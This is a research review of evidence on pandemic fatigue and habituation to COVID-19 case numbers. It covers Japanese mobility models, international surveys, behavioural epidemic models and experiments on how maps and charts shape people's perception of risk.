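Here $\Delta y_{it}$ is the change in visits in prefecture $i$ on day $t$, and $p$ is a delay of one to seven days. $E_{it}$ is 1 while the prefecture is under a state of emergency and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $\beta_s$ and $\gamma_s$ can take a different value in each wave $s$, and $\beta_s$ also differs between the rising and falling phases of a wave. The omitted terms cover vaccination, weather, days of the week, conditions in other prefectures, and unobserved influences that affected all the prefectures to different degrees. Instead of the logarithm, Fukui used a similar function that can handle days with no cases.

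Because the model uses logarithms, a rise from 50 cases to 100 counts the same as a rise from 5,000 to 10,000, as in the Weber–Fechner law. The model therefore already allows for each extra case having less effect when counts are high. If $\beta_s$ shrinks from one wave to the next, the response has weakened by more than this compression would predict.

The table shows the size of each response in percentage points. For cases, each figure is the largest Fukui found among the seven delays. Rising cases and emergencies reduced visits, while falling cases increased them.

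| Wave | Main variant | Response to rising cases | Compared with first wave | Response to falling cases | Response to state of emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early strains | 1.09 | 100% | 0.48 | 3.48 |
| 2 | Early strains | 0.71 | 65% | 0.39 | None declared |
| 3 | Early strains | 0.29 | 27% | Close to zero | 0.27 |
| 4 | Alpha | 0.50 | 46% | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| 5 | Delta | 0.38 | 35% | Not significant | 0.56 |
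| 6 | Omicron | 0.42 | 39% | 0.65 | None declared |

Judging by Fukui's equations, 1.09 is the effect of increasing the logarithm of cases by one, which means multiplying cases by about 2.7. A doubling of cases would then have reduced visits by about 0.76 percentage points in the first wave and 0.20 in the third. Fukui describes 1.09 as the effect of a 1% rise in cases, but that is implausibly large. A doubling is about 70 times as large as a 1% rise on a logarithmic scale, so a week in which cases doubled would have cut visits by 76 percentage points. Under either interpretation, the response in the third wave was 27% of the response in the first.

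The drop from the first wave to the third is more than five times its approximate standard error, far too large to be statistical noise. The rise from the third wave to the fourth is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but much less certain. The differences between the last three waves are small enough to be chance. Fukui found the same general pattern, a fall over three waves and then a partial recovery, when measuring the response to the number of cases rather than their growth. Time spent at home also responded much less after the first wave.

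Fukui calls the decline over the first three waves habituation and attributes the later recovery to new variants making people more fearful and cautious. That recovery could be dishabituation, but people may also have reacted more because the new variants were more dangerous. The model has no data on how severe each variant was in each prefecture.

In the sixth wave, visits responded more to falling cases than to rising ones, so people were still taking the numbers into account, at least when cases were falling.

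The responses to local cases look small partly because of what the model measures. If a frightening national total kept people at home all over Japan, the model would attribute most of that effect to unobserved influences shared by the prefectures. The estimated response to local cases reflects whether people cut back more where cases were growing faster. The results therefore show a weaker reaction to local case growth, but they can't show how much the national figures changed behavior across the country. They also describe prefectures rather than individuals, so the average response could fall because everyone reacted somewhat less or because some people stopped reacting entirely.

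### Getting used to emergencies

The response to Japan's states of emergency fell from 3.48 in the first to 0.27 in the second, rose to 1.21 in the third and fell to 0.56 in the fourth. Simple habituation would predict a steady decline. An emergency did not legally compel people to stay at home, so the authorities relied on requests. Fukui points out that these requests were very strong in the first emergency, weaker in the second, stronger again in the third and weaker in the fourth. On this account, people were responding to what the authorities asked of them.

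The length of each emergency may also have affected the results. Suppose visits fall by 20 points in the first week of an emergency and then stay there. The weekly change is −20 in the first week and zero after that, which averages −4 over a five-week emergency but only −2 over a ten-week one. The model gives each emergency a single coefficient for its whole duration, so a long emergency can appear to have less effect than a short one even if people cut back by the same amount.

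Fukui cites two analyses by other researchers that did find emergencies lost their effect, and attributes the disagreement to differences in the models, including how they handle travel between prefectures. The period covered can also matter. *Influence of trip distance and population density on intra-city mobility patterns* (2022) reports that in Tokyo the effects of both case numbers and lockdowns were smaller in the second half of its data, which end in March 2021. Fukui's figures also show both effects declining steeply up to that point, and the partial recovery came in the fourth wave, that spring.

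### Distancing and masks in other countries

A larger international comparison covers March to December 2020, before vaccines were widely available. It combines 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124 countries, and adjusts for how strict each government's policies were. On a five-point scale, people's reported avoidance of gatherings fell by 0.68 points between the first and sixth months of restrictions. By the eighth month it had partly recovered, to 0.54 points below where it started. Compared with the first month, visits to shops and places of recreation were 19 percentage points higher in the sixth month and about 16 points higher in the ninth.

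Mask wearing rose throughout, and by the eighth month it was almost a point higher on the same five-point scale. So as people became less willing to keep their distance, they took up a less demanding precaution. Early mask shortages and changing social norms probably contributed to the rise, so mask wearing is a poor measure of how alarmed people were.

The recovery in distancing reversed only 18% of the earlier decline in the survey answers, and only 5% after the researchers also adjusted for the trend in deaths, Google searches for "COVID" and the temperature. This suggests that much of the recovery was a response to changing circumstances, possibly including rising deaths. The earlier decline mostly remained after the same adjustments, and it was milder in countries where more people say they trust strangers.

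These results show how much people kept their distance under rules of a given strictness, not how much they responded to the published numbers. Someone might go out more in September than in April and still cancel a dinner whenever local cases double. Someone else might keep the same routine every week without ever checking the figures.

The second possibility resembles what happened later in the Netherlands. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* describes a study that questioned 20,475 people in six rounds from December 2020 to March 2022. Public support for most protective measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy. Adherence responded less to either and was mostly stable, though it differed between measures.

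The stable adherence in the Dutch data counts against the idea that compliance kept falling throughout the pandemic. But the data begin nine months after the first restrictions, so they can't show whether adherence had fallen before levelling off. Stable adherence may also mean that people had formed habits, which can protect them when a new wave arrives but may be slow to adjust when the danger changes.

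### Inferring a weaker response from the epidemic itself

Phone data and death counts from 2020 suggest that people began moving around more before daily deaths had peaked. A model in which people always respond to deaths in the same way doesn't predict this, so some modellers have tried models in which the response weakens over time.

Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal (2020), in *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves*, added such a response to a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects $R$ others on average. When daily cases $X$ are below a threshold $X^*$, society relaxes and $R$ rises. When cases are above the threshold, restrictions and caution bring $R$ down:

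$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto -\nu(t)\left(\frac{X}{X^*} - 1\right), \qquad \nu(t) = \begin{cases} \nu_1 & \text{if } X < X^* \\ \nu_2\, e^{-\nu_3 t} & \text{if } X > X^* \end{cases}$$

The "relaxation rate" $\nu_1$ sets how quickly society relaxes when cases are low, and the "intervention rate" $\nu_2$ sets how strongly it reacts when they are high. The "fatigue rate" $\nu_3$ makes this reaction decay over time. Time is in units of eight days, the average infectious period in the model. A fatigue rate of 0.05, for example, would halve the reaction about every 16 weeks, so the same excess of cases over the threshold would bring $R$ down only half as fast as it had 16 weeks earlier.

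The model can reproduce a second wave larger than the first, which many European countries had in autumn 2020, only if it includes fatigue. Without fatigue, its waves shrink over time. After fitting the model to data from individual countries, Rypdal and colleagues concluded that the main cause of Europe's strong second wave was a failure to enforce interventions that autumn rather than the relaxation during the summer.

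The fatigue in this model could reflect the behavior of governments as much as that of the public. $R$ would fall more slowly if a government delayed closing bars or if people ignored the case counts. The modeled reaction also weakens over time whether or not anyone has been exposed to high case numbers, and it never recovers after a quiet period, whereas a habituated response typically does. The model also has no term for winter or new variants, so if the virus spread more easily in cold weather, the fitted fatigue rate could partly reflect that.

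In the model in *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic* (Atkeson, 2021), transmission varies with the seasons and falls as daily deaths rise. Atkeson models pandemic fatigue as a single drop, late in 2020, in how strongly transmission responds to deaths. With seasonal variation and fatigue included, the model closely reproduced the course of deaths in the United States and the United Kingdom. Atkeson attributes most of the surge in deaths at the end of the year to fatigue rather than the new variant.

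In a simplified version of such a model, daily deaths $D$ multiply the transmission rate by $e^{-\kappa D}$, where $\kappa$ is how strongly people respond to deaths. If 1,000 daily deaths at first cut transmission by half, then after $\kappa$ halves they cut it by only 29%. It now takes 2,000 daily deaths to make people as cautious as 1,000 once did. If nothing else has changed, the epidemic stops growing only when daily deaths reach twice the earlier number.

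However, a model of this form can indicate fatigue where there is none. It assumes that each additional death has the same proportional effect on transmission, whether the day's toll rises from 100 to 101 or from 3,000 to 3,001. If people instead respond roughly as the Weber–Fechner law describes, each additional death has less effect when the toll is already high. A population whose sensitivity had never changed could then appear fatigued when deaths reached new highs. Fukui's results are less open to this objection because they measure the response to proportional changes in cases, but they come from one country, where people were free to ignore the authorities' requests.

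## Was the weaker response habituation, fatigue or sensible adjustment?

For *Exploring barriers and facilitators of physical distancing* (2021), Farrell, Durand and colleagues interviewed 25 people in Ireland in autumn 2020 about keeping their distance from others. They grouped some of the answers under the theme "habituation to threat". One woman remarked that "the yellow 'X's on the floor have gotten a bit grubby", so the pandemic must be over. Her remark does sound like habituation to a sign, but under the same theme, a student said that people knew more about the virus and the panic had gone, and a casual worker described being emotionally worn down. Learning and exhaustion can also make people respond less, but they are different from habituation.

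At least seven explanations could account for the weaker response to COVID-19 numbers. The table gives the pattern that each one predicts.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Habituation to the number | The more often people have seen such numbers, the less a given number affects them, even if they still judge the risk correctly. Some of the response returns after a quiet period or a striking event. |
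| Weariness of costly behaviour | People give up demanding precautions before easy ones, especially after long periods of strict rules. They may still be afraid. |
| Better knowledge of the risk | People look things up less and drop precautions that do little. A quiet period doesn't reverse this. |
| Vaccines and treatment | People respond less to cases once vaccination begins, but about as much as before to hospital admissions and deaths. |
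| Economic need | People who can't afford to miss work follow advice less, though they are just as willing. Financial support narrows the gap. |
| Falling trust | People follow official advice less after a scandal or a visible failure, mainly in the places where it happened. |
| Less reliable case counts | People respond less to cases but not to deaths. |

### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

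In March 2020 the British government gave behavioural fatigue as one reason for delaying stricter measures. The Guardian then published an article arguing that the idea had no scientific basis. The Mind Hacks blog post *Do we suffer 'behavioural fatigue' for pandemic prevention measures?* (2020) replied that there were many relevant studies.

The evidence from earlier pandemics was ambiguous, though. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers surveyed Hong Kong residents 13 times between April and November. People kept up hygiene measures such as masks but distanced less and less. They may have grown tired of distancing, or they may have become less worried about infection, since the psychologist Nigel Harvey noted in *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) that their worry declined over the same months.

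It is hard to tell these explanations apart just from which precautions people keep. Suppose someone thinks that wearing a mask and skipping a family dinner each provide 10 units of protection. The burden of wearing the mask is 1 unit and the burden of skipping the dinner is 7, so at first this person does both. If the risk then seems half as large, each precaution seems to provide only 5 units of protection, so the person still wears the mask but goes to the dinner. The same thing happens if the risk seems unchanged but missing the family has become so painful that the burden of skipping the dinner rises to 11.

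This weakens an argument in *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind the 124-country comparison of distancing. The post argues that if people had mainly been responding to risk, distancing and mask wearing would have moved together, but distancing fell as mask wearing rose. A lower perceived risk could also make people drop only the more burdensome precaution, however. Neither a lower perceived risk nor weariness explains why mask wearing rose. The post suggests that people formed a habit, much as drivers come to feel uncomfortable without a seat belt.

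By October 2020 the term "pandemic fatigue" was widely used, and the World Health Organization's *Pandemic fatigue* offered governments a framework for reviving public support for precautions. Michie, West and Harvey objected to the term in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (The BMJ, 2020), arguing that British surveys showed no continuing decline in adherence. Most people had followed most of the rules since March. The share following all of them had fallen at first but had changed little since July. Stress about COVID-19 had also risen in recent weeks as infections increased, so people were still reacting to the epidemic.

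Part of the disagreement was about what counts as fatigue. Michie and colleagues said the word could mean tiredness, an impaired ability to do something, or distress caused by prolonged hardship. People who oppose a lockdown because they would lose their jobs, or who have stopped trusting the government, aren't necessarily fatigued in any of these senses. In May 2020 the UK government defended Dominic Cummings, a political adviser who many people believed had broken the distancing rules. Trust in the government dropped sharply, and this appears to have worsened a decline in complete adherence to the rules in England late that month.

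Reicher and Drury pressed the case further in *Pandemic fatigue?*, published in January 2021. They reported that around 90% or more of people were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. They argued that the public thought adherence was lower because the news covers house parties rather than people sitting at home. Self-isolation was the exception, with only about 18% of those who should have isolated doing so. In the first lockdown, the most deprived people had been three times less likely to self-isolate than the most affluent, but just as motivated. In New York, where the authorities provided money, food and hotel rooms, adherence to isolation was as high as 95%. The comparison is suggestive, but the New York figure rests partly on a personal communication from one of the mayor's advisers, and the two places may have measured isolation differently.

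Low self-isolation is good evidence that people faced practical obstacles, but not much evidence of whether their response weakened over time. As Michie and colleagues noted, self-isolation appears to have been low throughout the pandemic, so a factor that got worse over time can't easily explain it. A decline in other precautions also can't be explained by obstacles that stayed the same.

### Following the same people

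An average can stay flat while some people give up and others become more careful. The University College London survey that both sets of critics cited followed the same people over time, so researchers could check for this. They used answers from 50,851 British adults who had rated how closely they were following official recommendations, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so), at least three times between April 2020 and February 2021.

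The researchers then grouped people by how their answers changed over time. About 33% reported high compliance throughout. Another 53%, in two groups, started high, slipped over the summer and returned to roughly their earlier level in the second wave. The remaining 15% became much less compliant during the first lockdown and only partly recovered, though even they reported compliance of about 5 out of 7 by the end.

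The critics were therefore right about most people, but roughly one in seven followed the pattern that behavioural fatigue would produce. People in this group tended to be younger, more willing to take risks, less empathetic and less conscientious. Crowded housing made little difference. These findings are hard to reconcile with Reicher and Drury's view that non-adherence is "a matter of practicality, not psychology". But their evidence is strongest for self-isolation, while the survey covered recommendations in general.

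The true share of people whose compliance declined may have been higher, because the participants had volunteered for a survey about COVID-19 and those who complied less were more likely to drop out. The recommendations also changed, so a person could answer 7 in both April and July while doing much less in July.

The recovery in winter resembles the spontaneous recovery of a habituated response. But the government had also imposed a new lockdown and deaths had risen again, so people had other reasons to become more careful.

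### Asking people how tired they were

It is circular to infer fatigue from falling adherence and then use fatigue to explain the fall. Researchers in Denmark and Germany avoided this by asking people about fatigue directly, in surveys of 34,582 people from October 2020 to September 2021. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

Three statements measured information fatigue: being tired of COVID-19 discussions in the media, being sick of hearing about the disease, and trying to change the subject when friends or family talked about it. The other three measured behavioural fatigue: feeling strained by the rules, being tired of holding back to protect vulnerable people, and losing the spirit to fight the virus. People who scored high on one kind of fatigue usually scored high on the other, with correlations of 0.69 in Denmark and 0.78 in Germany. Still,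 a model with two kinds of fatigue fitted the answers much better than one with a single kind.

Fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021, levelled off for a time in Germany, and then fell in both countries until September. The pattern was much the same after the researchers adjusted for cases, deaths, transmission speed and policy strictness. So fatigue doesn't simply build up for as long as a crisis lasts. But the surveys began months into the pandemic, so they missed any earlier rise.

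The table shows the percentage of variation in each behaviour that fatigue accounted for, after adjusting for the date. These percentages are converted from the effect sizes the researchers reported.

| Behaviour | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping informed | 14% | 12% |
| Physical distancing | 4% | 10% |
| Hygiene | 4% | 7% |
| Wearing masks | Under 1% | 5% |

More fatigued people did less of everything, but fatigue was most strongly linked to not keeping informed. Some of that link is almost automatic, because half the statements used to measure fatigue are about being tired of hearing or talking about COVID-19, and someone who agrees with those is unlikely to report following the news closely.

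These percentages mostly compare different people. A smaller Danish panel, with 341 to 438 people in each round, followed the same people over time. When people became more fatigued, they kept themselves slightly less informed and were slightly less careful about hygiene, but their distancing and mask wearing didn't clearly change. Fatigue is therefore more useful for identifying who followed the advice less than for explaining why a population's response weakened.

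The Danish and German researchers expect people to look for less information as a pandemic goes on, through saturation and habituation, even without fatigue. They use "information fatigue" only for a decline beyond that. The distinction makes sense, because a person who has habituated to the daily count barely notices it, while a fatigued person finds it unpleasant and changes the subject. But the surveys don't provide an estimate of how much information seeking would have fallen without fatigue, so they can't show how much of the actual decline was due to fatigue.

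Fear might help to separate habituation from fatigue, since habituation should make people less afraid. *Prevalence and influencing factors of pandemic fatigue among Chinese public* surveyed 1,354 residents of Xi'an in early 2022. The main sign of fatigue was being sick of hearing about COVID-19, and more fearful people were more likely to be fatigued, the opposite of what habituation would suggest. They seem to have been avoiding a subject that still upset them. Results were mixed in Denmark and Germany, where people who worried more about consequences such as losing a loved one or a recession were more fatigued, but people who felt more threatened by the virus itself were less so.

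To test whether fatigue affects behaviour, the same researchers ran an online experiment with 1,584 Americans. One group wrote about what had recently demotivated them from taking precautions and keeping informed, another about what had motivated them, and a control group about ordinary events. All three then rated how strongly they intended to take precautions and stay informed over the next two weeks. On a seven-point scale, the demotivated group averaged 5.65, the control group 5.86 and the motivated group 5.94. Only the demotivated group differed significantly from the others.

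The experiment shows that thinking about reasons not to comply can slightly weaken people's intention to comply. It is less informative about the exhaustion of a long winter under restrictions, which a few minutes of writing can't reproduce. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, and nobody observed how participants behaved afterwards.

### Less attention, but more protection

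A small survey in Hong Kong suggests that people who stop following the numbers do not necessarily stop protecting themselves. For *Health-Promoting Behaviors, Risk Perceptions, and Attention to COVID-19-Related Information* (2021), Xu, Chen and colleagues asked 180 people in summer 2020 about the previous week and about Chinese New Year in January, when the outbreak began. The table gives their average answers on five-point scales.

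| Measure | January 2020 | Summer 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to COVID-19 information | 4.08 | 3.62 |
| Psychological fear | 3.25 | 2.86 |
| Preventive behaviour | 4.16 | 4.27 |
| Perceived likelihood of infection | 4.23 | 4.26 |

Attention and fear fell, preventive behaviour rose slightly, and the change in perceived likelihood was not significant. These people apparently became calmer without coming to think they were safe. A tracker that measured only attention or fear would have been misleading about how well they were protecting themselves.

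The respondents were recalling how they had felt and acted about half a year earlier, and two thirds of them were under 30. The government had introduced stricter rules in the meantime, which could have kept preventive behaviour high even if people had become less willing to take precautions on their own. The measure of prevention combined mask-wearing, handwashing and avoiding crowds, so a rise in one could hide a fall in another.

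Larger surveys in Hong Kong did find such a split. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* compares 765 people surveyed in March 2020 with 651 surveyed in December. Hygiene remained high, but distancing declined significantly even though cases and deaths were rising. The small survey therefore shows that people can keep protecting themselves after their attention fades, but not that they maintain every precaution.

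People in Hong Kong also kept responding to case numbers. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue impedes mitigation of COVID-19 in Hong Kong*, estimated that 100 more reported cases a day would lead 6.6% more people to worry about infection and 3.8% more to avoid social gatherings. An earlier abstract by Du and colleagues reported that compliance was only 1.5% to 5.5% lower in the fourth wave, in the winter of 2020–21, than in the third. During the fourth wave, mentions of the virus in counselling sessions no longer followed the case count. Young people may have stopped mentioning it to counsellors while most of the city continued to take precautions.

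Even a small drop in compliance could matter if it let the virus spread faster. Du and colleagues estimated that the fourth wave would have been 14% smaller without fatigue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% larger to 81% smaller. So despite the paper's title, this estimate doesn't establish that fatigue made the wave worse.

### The political cost of long restrictions

People can keep following the rules while coming to resent the government that sets them. In *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) analysed 49,116 survey responses from eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. They measured fatigue by asking whether people felt unable to keep up with the restrictions for much longer.

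Fatigue rose by about 5.8 points every six months on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 3.3 points higher when restrictions were much stricter, and 2.2 points lower when there were about ten more daily deaths per million people. All three effects are modest. The last one counts against the idea that people had become indifferent to the death toll, because indifferent people would not have found restrictions easier to bear when more people were dying. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research project, suggested in Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* that governments might limit fatigue by tightening and loosening restrictions as needed.

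On scales from 0 to 100, the most fatigued people scored 40 points higher than the least fatigued on opposition to COVID-19 restrictions, 28 points higher on support for protests against government policy and 14 points higher on distrust of the government. These gaps could exist because people who already disliked the government found its rules more tiring. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also compared each person's answers over time. In that comparison, a change from the lowest to the highest level of fatigue predicted increases of 12, 9 and 4 points, respectively.

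That comparison removes the influence of stable traits, such as a lifelong distrust of politicians, but not of everything that changes at the same time as fatigue. Someone who loses their job in a lockdown may become both more tired of restrictions and angrier with the government. Frederik Jørgensen's description of fatigue as "a direct cause of political discontent", quoted in Aarhus University's summary, is therefore somewhat too strong. But the within-person results make it likely that fatigue contributed.

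People seem to have directed their resentment at institutions rather than at one another. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* reports that when people in four Western democracies felt more burdened by the pandemic, they supported their political system less, but their solidarity with one another showed no systematic change. In both sets of surveys, the burden came from living through the pandemic and its restrictions, so the surveys offer no evidence that publishing daily figures would cause the same discontent without that burden.

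### Which explanations can be told apart

Vaccines can't explain the declines of 2020, because few people had access to them until 2021. They matter much more after that. In November 2021, Spain had more reported infections than a year earlier (323 per 100,000 people over two weeks, up from 266), but COVID-19 patients occupied 4.5% of hospital beds rather than 11.5%, and about 89% of the target population had received two doses of a vaccine. Survey respondents there considered infection both less likely and less serious than a year earlier, and took fewer precautions. Much of this change was reasonable, though it would look like complacency to someone who saw only the case count. Average fatigue had barely risen, from 17.1 to 17.5 on a scale from 6 to 30, and people were less tired of debates about COVID-19. The government had also relaxed many rules, which would reduce precautions even if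 nobody's attitude had changed.

Changes in testing also altered what a case count meant. But a constant undercount doesn't change how fast cases appear to grow, so it can't easily explain why the response to case growth weakened over Japan's first three waves. It also can't explain why English-language tweets became less negative in late 2020 as American deaths rose sharply.

Looser rules also explain only part of the weaker response. In the comparison of 124 countries, when policy and the passage of time could each explain the same variation in distancing, the researchers credited policy. Time still predicted some of the remaining variation, so something besides policy changed. The result doesn't identify the cause, because weariness, knowledge and habituation can all grow over time.

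Economic need is easier to identify when it keeps people from isolating at all than when it gradually makes them less willing to. *Pandemic Fatigue and Preferences for COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures* reports an experiment in China in which 689 people chose between sets of pandemic measures with different consequences. More fatigued people gave less weight to the risk of infection and more to lost income. This is fairly direct evidence that fatigue goes with being less responsive to risk. But people with lower incomes were also more fatigued, and they have good reason to care more about losing money, so need can be hard to separate from fatigue. Distrust can be hard to separate from fatigue too. Researchers could look for the effect of the Cummings affair because it happened at a known time and place. But in the Danish and German surveys, distrust of institutions was among the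 strongest correlates of fatigue, and either could lead to the other.

The evidence is weakest on habituation to the numbers themselves, because none of these surveys recorded both how many times each person had seen the case count and how they reacted to a new one. If people were habituating, the response should have weakened sooner in those who checked a dashboard every day than in those who rarely saw one. But daily readers would also have learned more about the virus, so that comparison would need to account for what people knew.

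## Does the way the numbers are shown change how people respond?

If a chart barely affects people the first time they see it, there is little response to wear off. In *Exposure to Common Geographic COVID-19 Prevalence Maps and Public Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*, Thorpe, Scherer and colleagues (2021) tested whether pandemic maps had any effect on people. In May 2020 they randomly assigned 2,676 American adults to see no map or one of six maps from sources such as Johns Hopkins and The New York Times. They then asked participants about case numbers, the risk of infection and plans to follow health guidelines. Participants who were assigned a map could look at it while answering.

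The maps made almost no difference to how people saw their own risk. On a seven-point scale, people with a map averaged 3.79 and people without one averaged 3.83. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 0.12 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Scores for planning to follow the guidelines averaged 86.1 out of 100 with a map and 87.8 without. That difference could be chance, though such high scores left little room for a map to raise them. People with a map were slightly more optimistic about the next two weeks.

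People shown a map also knew slightly less about total cases than people shown no map, scoring 0.55 out of 1 rather than 0.60. This seems to be because some of the maps showed cases per head. People with those maps scored only 0.46 on total cases, probably because some of them mistook the per-head figures for totals. People with maps of totals scored 0.60, the same as people with no map. People did learn about cases per head from the per-head maps, scoring 0.56 on that topic, compared with 0.44 for people with no map.

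Most of these people must have seen a COVID-19 map before, though, because such maps had been in the news for months. The result could therefore mean that maps never had much effect on perceived risk, or that they had one in March that had worn off by May.

### Counts or rates

Which map people see can affect how they respond, even if adding a map does not. In June 2020, Engel, Rodden and Tabellini randomly showed 1,751 residents of the US state of Georgia one of two maps of the same outbreak (*Policies to influence perceptions about COVID-19 risk*, 2022). One coloured each county by its number of cases, the other by its cases per 100,000 people. The Atlanta area had the most cases because it has the most people, so the count map showed almost all of rural Georgia in the palest colour, despite a severe outbreak in the rural southwest.

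Among people who saw the count map, 53.2% thought the virus was more of an urban problem than a rural one, compared with 44.5% of those who saw the rate map. People who saw the rate map were also more worried about the spread of infection in Georgia, by over half a point on a ten-point scale, which is about as large as the gap between women and men.

The effect on worry about catching the virus appeared only where the two maps differed. Atlanta and Dougherty County were dark on both, and their residents were about equally worried whichever map they saw. Elsewhere, people who saw the rate map were almost half a point more worried. So people seem to have found their own county and reacted to its colour, rather than to how dark the map was overall. This may also help explain why Thorpe and colleagues found no effect on personal risk. A map of the whole country is good news for some viewers and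 bad news for others, and their reactions can cancel out in an average.

People who saw the rate map were slightly more supportive of measures against the virus than people who saw the count map, but their reported behaviour did not detectably differ. Because everyone saw a map, the experiment can't show whether the rate map raised concern or the count map lowered it.

Georgia's count maps were also flawed because their colour scale stretched as cases rose, which mattered most to regular readers. On 16 March the palest colour meant at most one case, and by 19 May it meant anything up to 760. A county could go from one case to 700 without changing colour. If a resident checked the map every day and felt nothing, they had not necessarily become habituated to bad news, because their county's colour had never changed.

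Counts can alarm people more than rates do. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number*, found that people perceived more risk from a total number of cases than from a rate with a fairly small denominator. Using a rate makes the printed number smaller, although it made the colour darker in rural Georgia.

Some other format choices seem to matter less. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found that people supported confinement to the same degree on either scale, although a logarithmic chart shows steady exponential growth as a straight line, which could make an epidemic look less alarming. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports a British experiment with five ways of presenting a person's own risk. The format accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how concerned people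 were about risky activities.

### Beliefs that changed and behaviour that didn't

A trial in Bangladesh came closer to testing a first exposure, because figures for local areas were hard to find there. Sardar (2020), *How COVID-19 Risk Information Affects Beliefs and Behaviors*, surveyed 2,302 migrant workers by phone in July 2020. The workers had come home from jobs abroad, and travel restrictions had stranded most of them. Only about 10% said they knew how many cases their district had. Interviewers gave a randomly chosen half of the workers the case counts for their district and for the country where they had worked. They also told this group the share of confirmed patients who had died, which was 1.27% in Bangladesh and 4.88% worldwide.

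Immediately afterwards, the informed group rated the risk of infection for themselves and their families 7.7% higher than the control group did. When Sardar's team called back nine to fifteen days later, the gap was still 6.2%. But the informed group took no more precautions, rating their own caution at 8.96 out of 10, compared with 9.01 in the control group.

Practical obstacles are an unlikely explanation. Sardar chose these workers partly because almost none of them had a job to go to in Bangladesh, and an infection could stop them returning to their jobs abroad. Sardar suggests instead that the two kinds of information offset each other. People had tended to underestimate how common the virus was and overestimate how often it killed, and the call corrected both errors. If someone judges the danger by multiplying the chance of infection by the chance that an infection is fatal, a 6.2%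 rise in the first and a 5.8% fall in the second leave the danger about the same. On this account, it was sensible for the workers not to change their behaviour.

The workers' median caution was also already 9 out of 10, so the scale could hide an increase in precautions, though not a decrease. Caution was self-reported, as it was in Georgia.

People may also know the case count but act on some other belief. For *Which Beliefs*, Heffetz and Ishai (2021) surveyed about 13,900 Americans, running a new survey every day between March and August 2020. People's beliefs about case counts closely followed the official figures. In principle, anyone can work out the average chance of infection from the case count, but the beliefs that predicted protective behaviour were inconsistent with those people had formed from the official information. A dashboard may therefore teach people the case count without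 changing their behaviour.

### Daily counts and running totals

Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, tested 34 ways to chart the same deaths, all available on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One basic choice is between showing new cases or deaths in each period and showing a running total.

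New cases can fall while the number of people who are still infected rises. If $A_t$ is the number of active cases at the end of week $t$, then

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \text{new}_t - \text{resolved}_t$$

where resolved cases are people who have recovered or died. Suppose a city has 300 new cases in one week and 150 resolved ones. Active cases rise by 150. The next week it has 250 new cases and 200 resolved ones, so active cases rise by another 50 even though new cases have fallen. A bath works in the same way. Turning the tap down doesn't lower the water if the tap is still running faster than the drain.

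Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, tested whether people understand this. In a single session, 551 American and Canadian students saw nine weekly updates to a chart of simulated cases and were asked to imagine that the cases were in their own city. After each update, they rated how concerned they would be about catching the virus. New cases peaked in week 3 and active cases in week 4.

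The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of the chart. The table shows average concern on a five-point scale. The last column gives the size of the drop in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| What the chart showed | Concern in week 3 | Concern in week 4 | Size of drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and resolved cases | 3.88 | 3.14 | 0.71 |
| The same, with the number of active cases printed above | 3.99 | 3.40 | 0.54 |
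| The same, with a second graph of active cases beside it | 4.07 | 3.63 | 0.41 |
| New, resolved and active cases on one graph, with a table of numbers | 4.03 | 4.00 | 0.03 |

With the ordinary chart, more than 60% of students became less concerned just as active cases peaked. Their stated willingness to take precautions also fell. Printing the right number above the chart helped only a little. Harman and colleagues say the fourth version worked because the line for active cases was on the same scale as the other lines and rose far above them.

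Repetition alone can't explain why concern fell among students who saw the ordinary chart, because students who saw the combined graph got just as many updates and stayed as concerned as before. Someone who saw only the falling ratings could easily have attributed them to habituation.

It is less clear that the drop was a mistake. Harman and colleagues treat active cases as the true measure of risk, but a person can remain an active case for some time after they stop being contagious. New cases are a fairly direct measure of how many people are catching the virus. If they fall while the number of contagious people is still rising, each contagious person must be infecting fewer others, perhaps because people are being careful. A student could therefore be right to expect things to improve, but one who went to a party because new cases had fallen would be doing so when the city had more contagious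 people than the week before.

Running totals can make a shrinking outbreak seem more dangerous, because they keep rising even as daily cases fall. UCLA Anderson Review's *Graphic Presentation of COVID-19 Data Can Skew Perceptions of Risk* describes an experiment by Nicholas Reinholtz, Sam Maglio and Stephen Spiller, who showed 596 people 20 days of data from one American state. Some saw new cases each day and others saw the running total. When daily cases were falling, people who saw the total thought the risk was higher than people who saw daily cases did. When daily cases were rising, both charts went up and the two groups judged the risk about the same.

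People's stated intentions followed a different pattern. Those who saw daily cases were more willing to do things like eat out and use public transport than those who saw totals, whether cases were rising or falling. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that authorities could therefore show totals to encourage caution. That might have been useful in a bad week, but totals would keep encouraging caution after the danger had passed, because they raise concern without making it more responsive to changes in risk.

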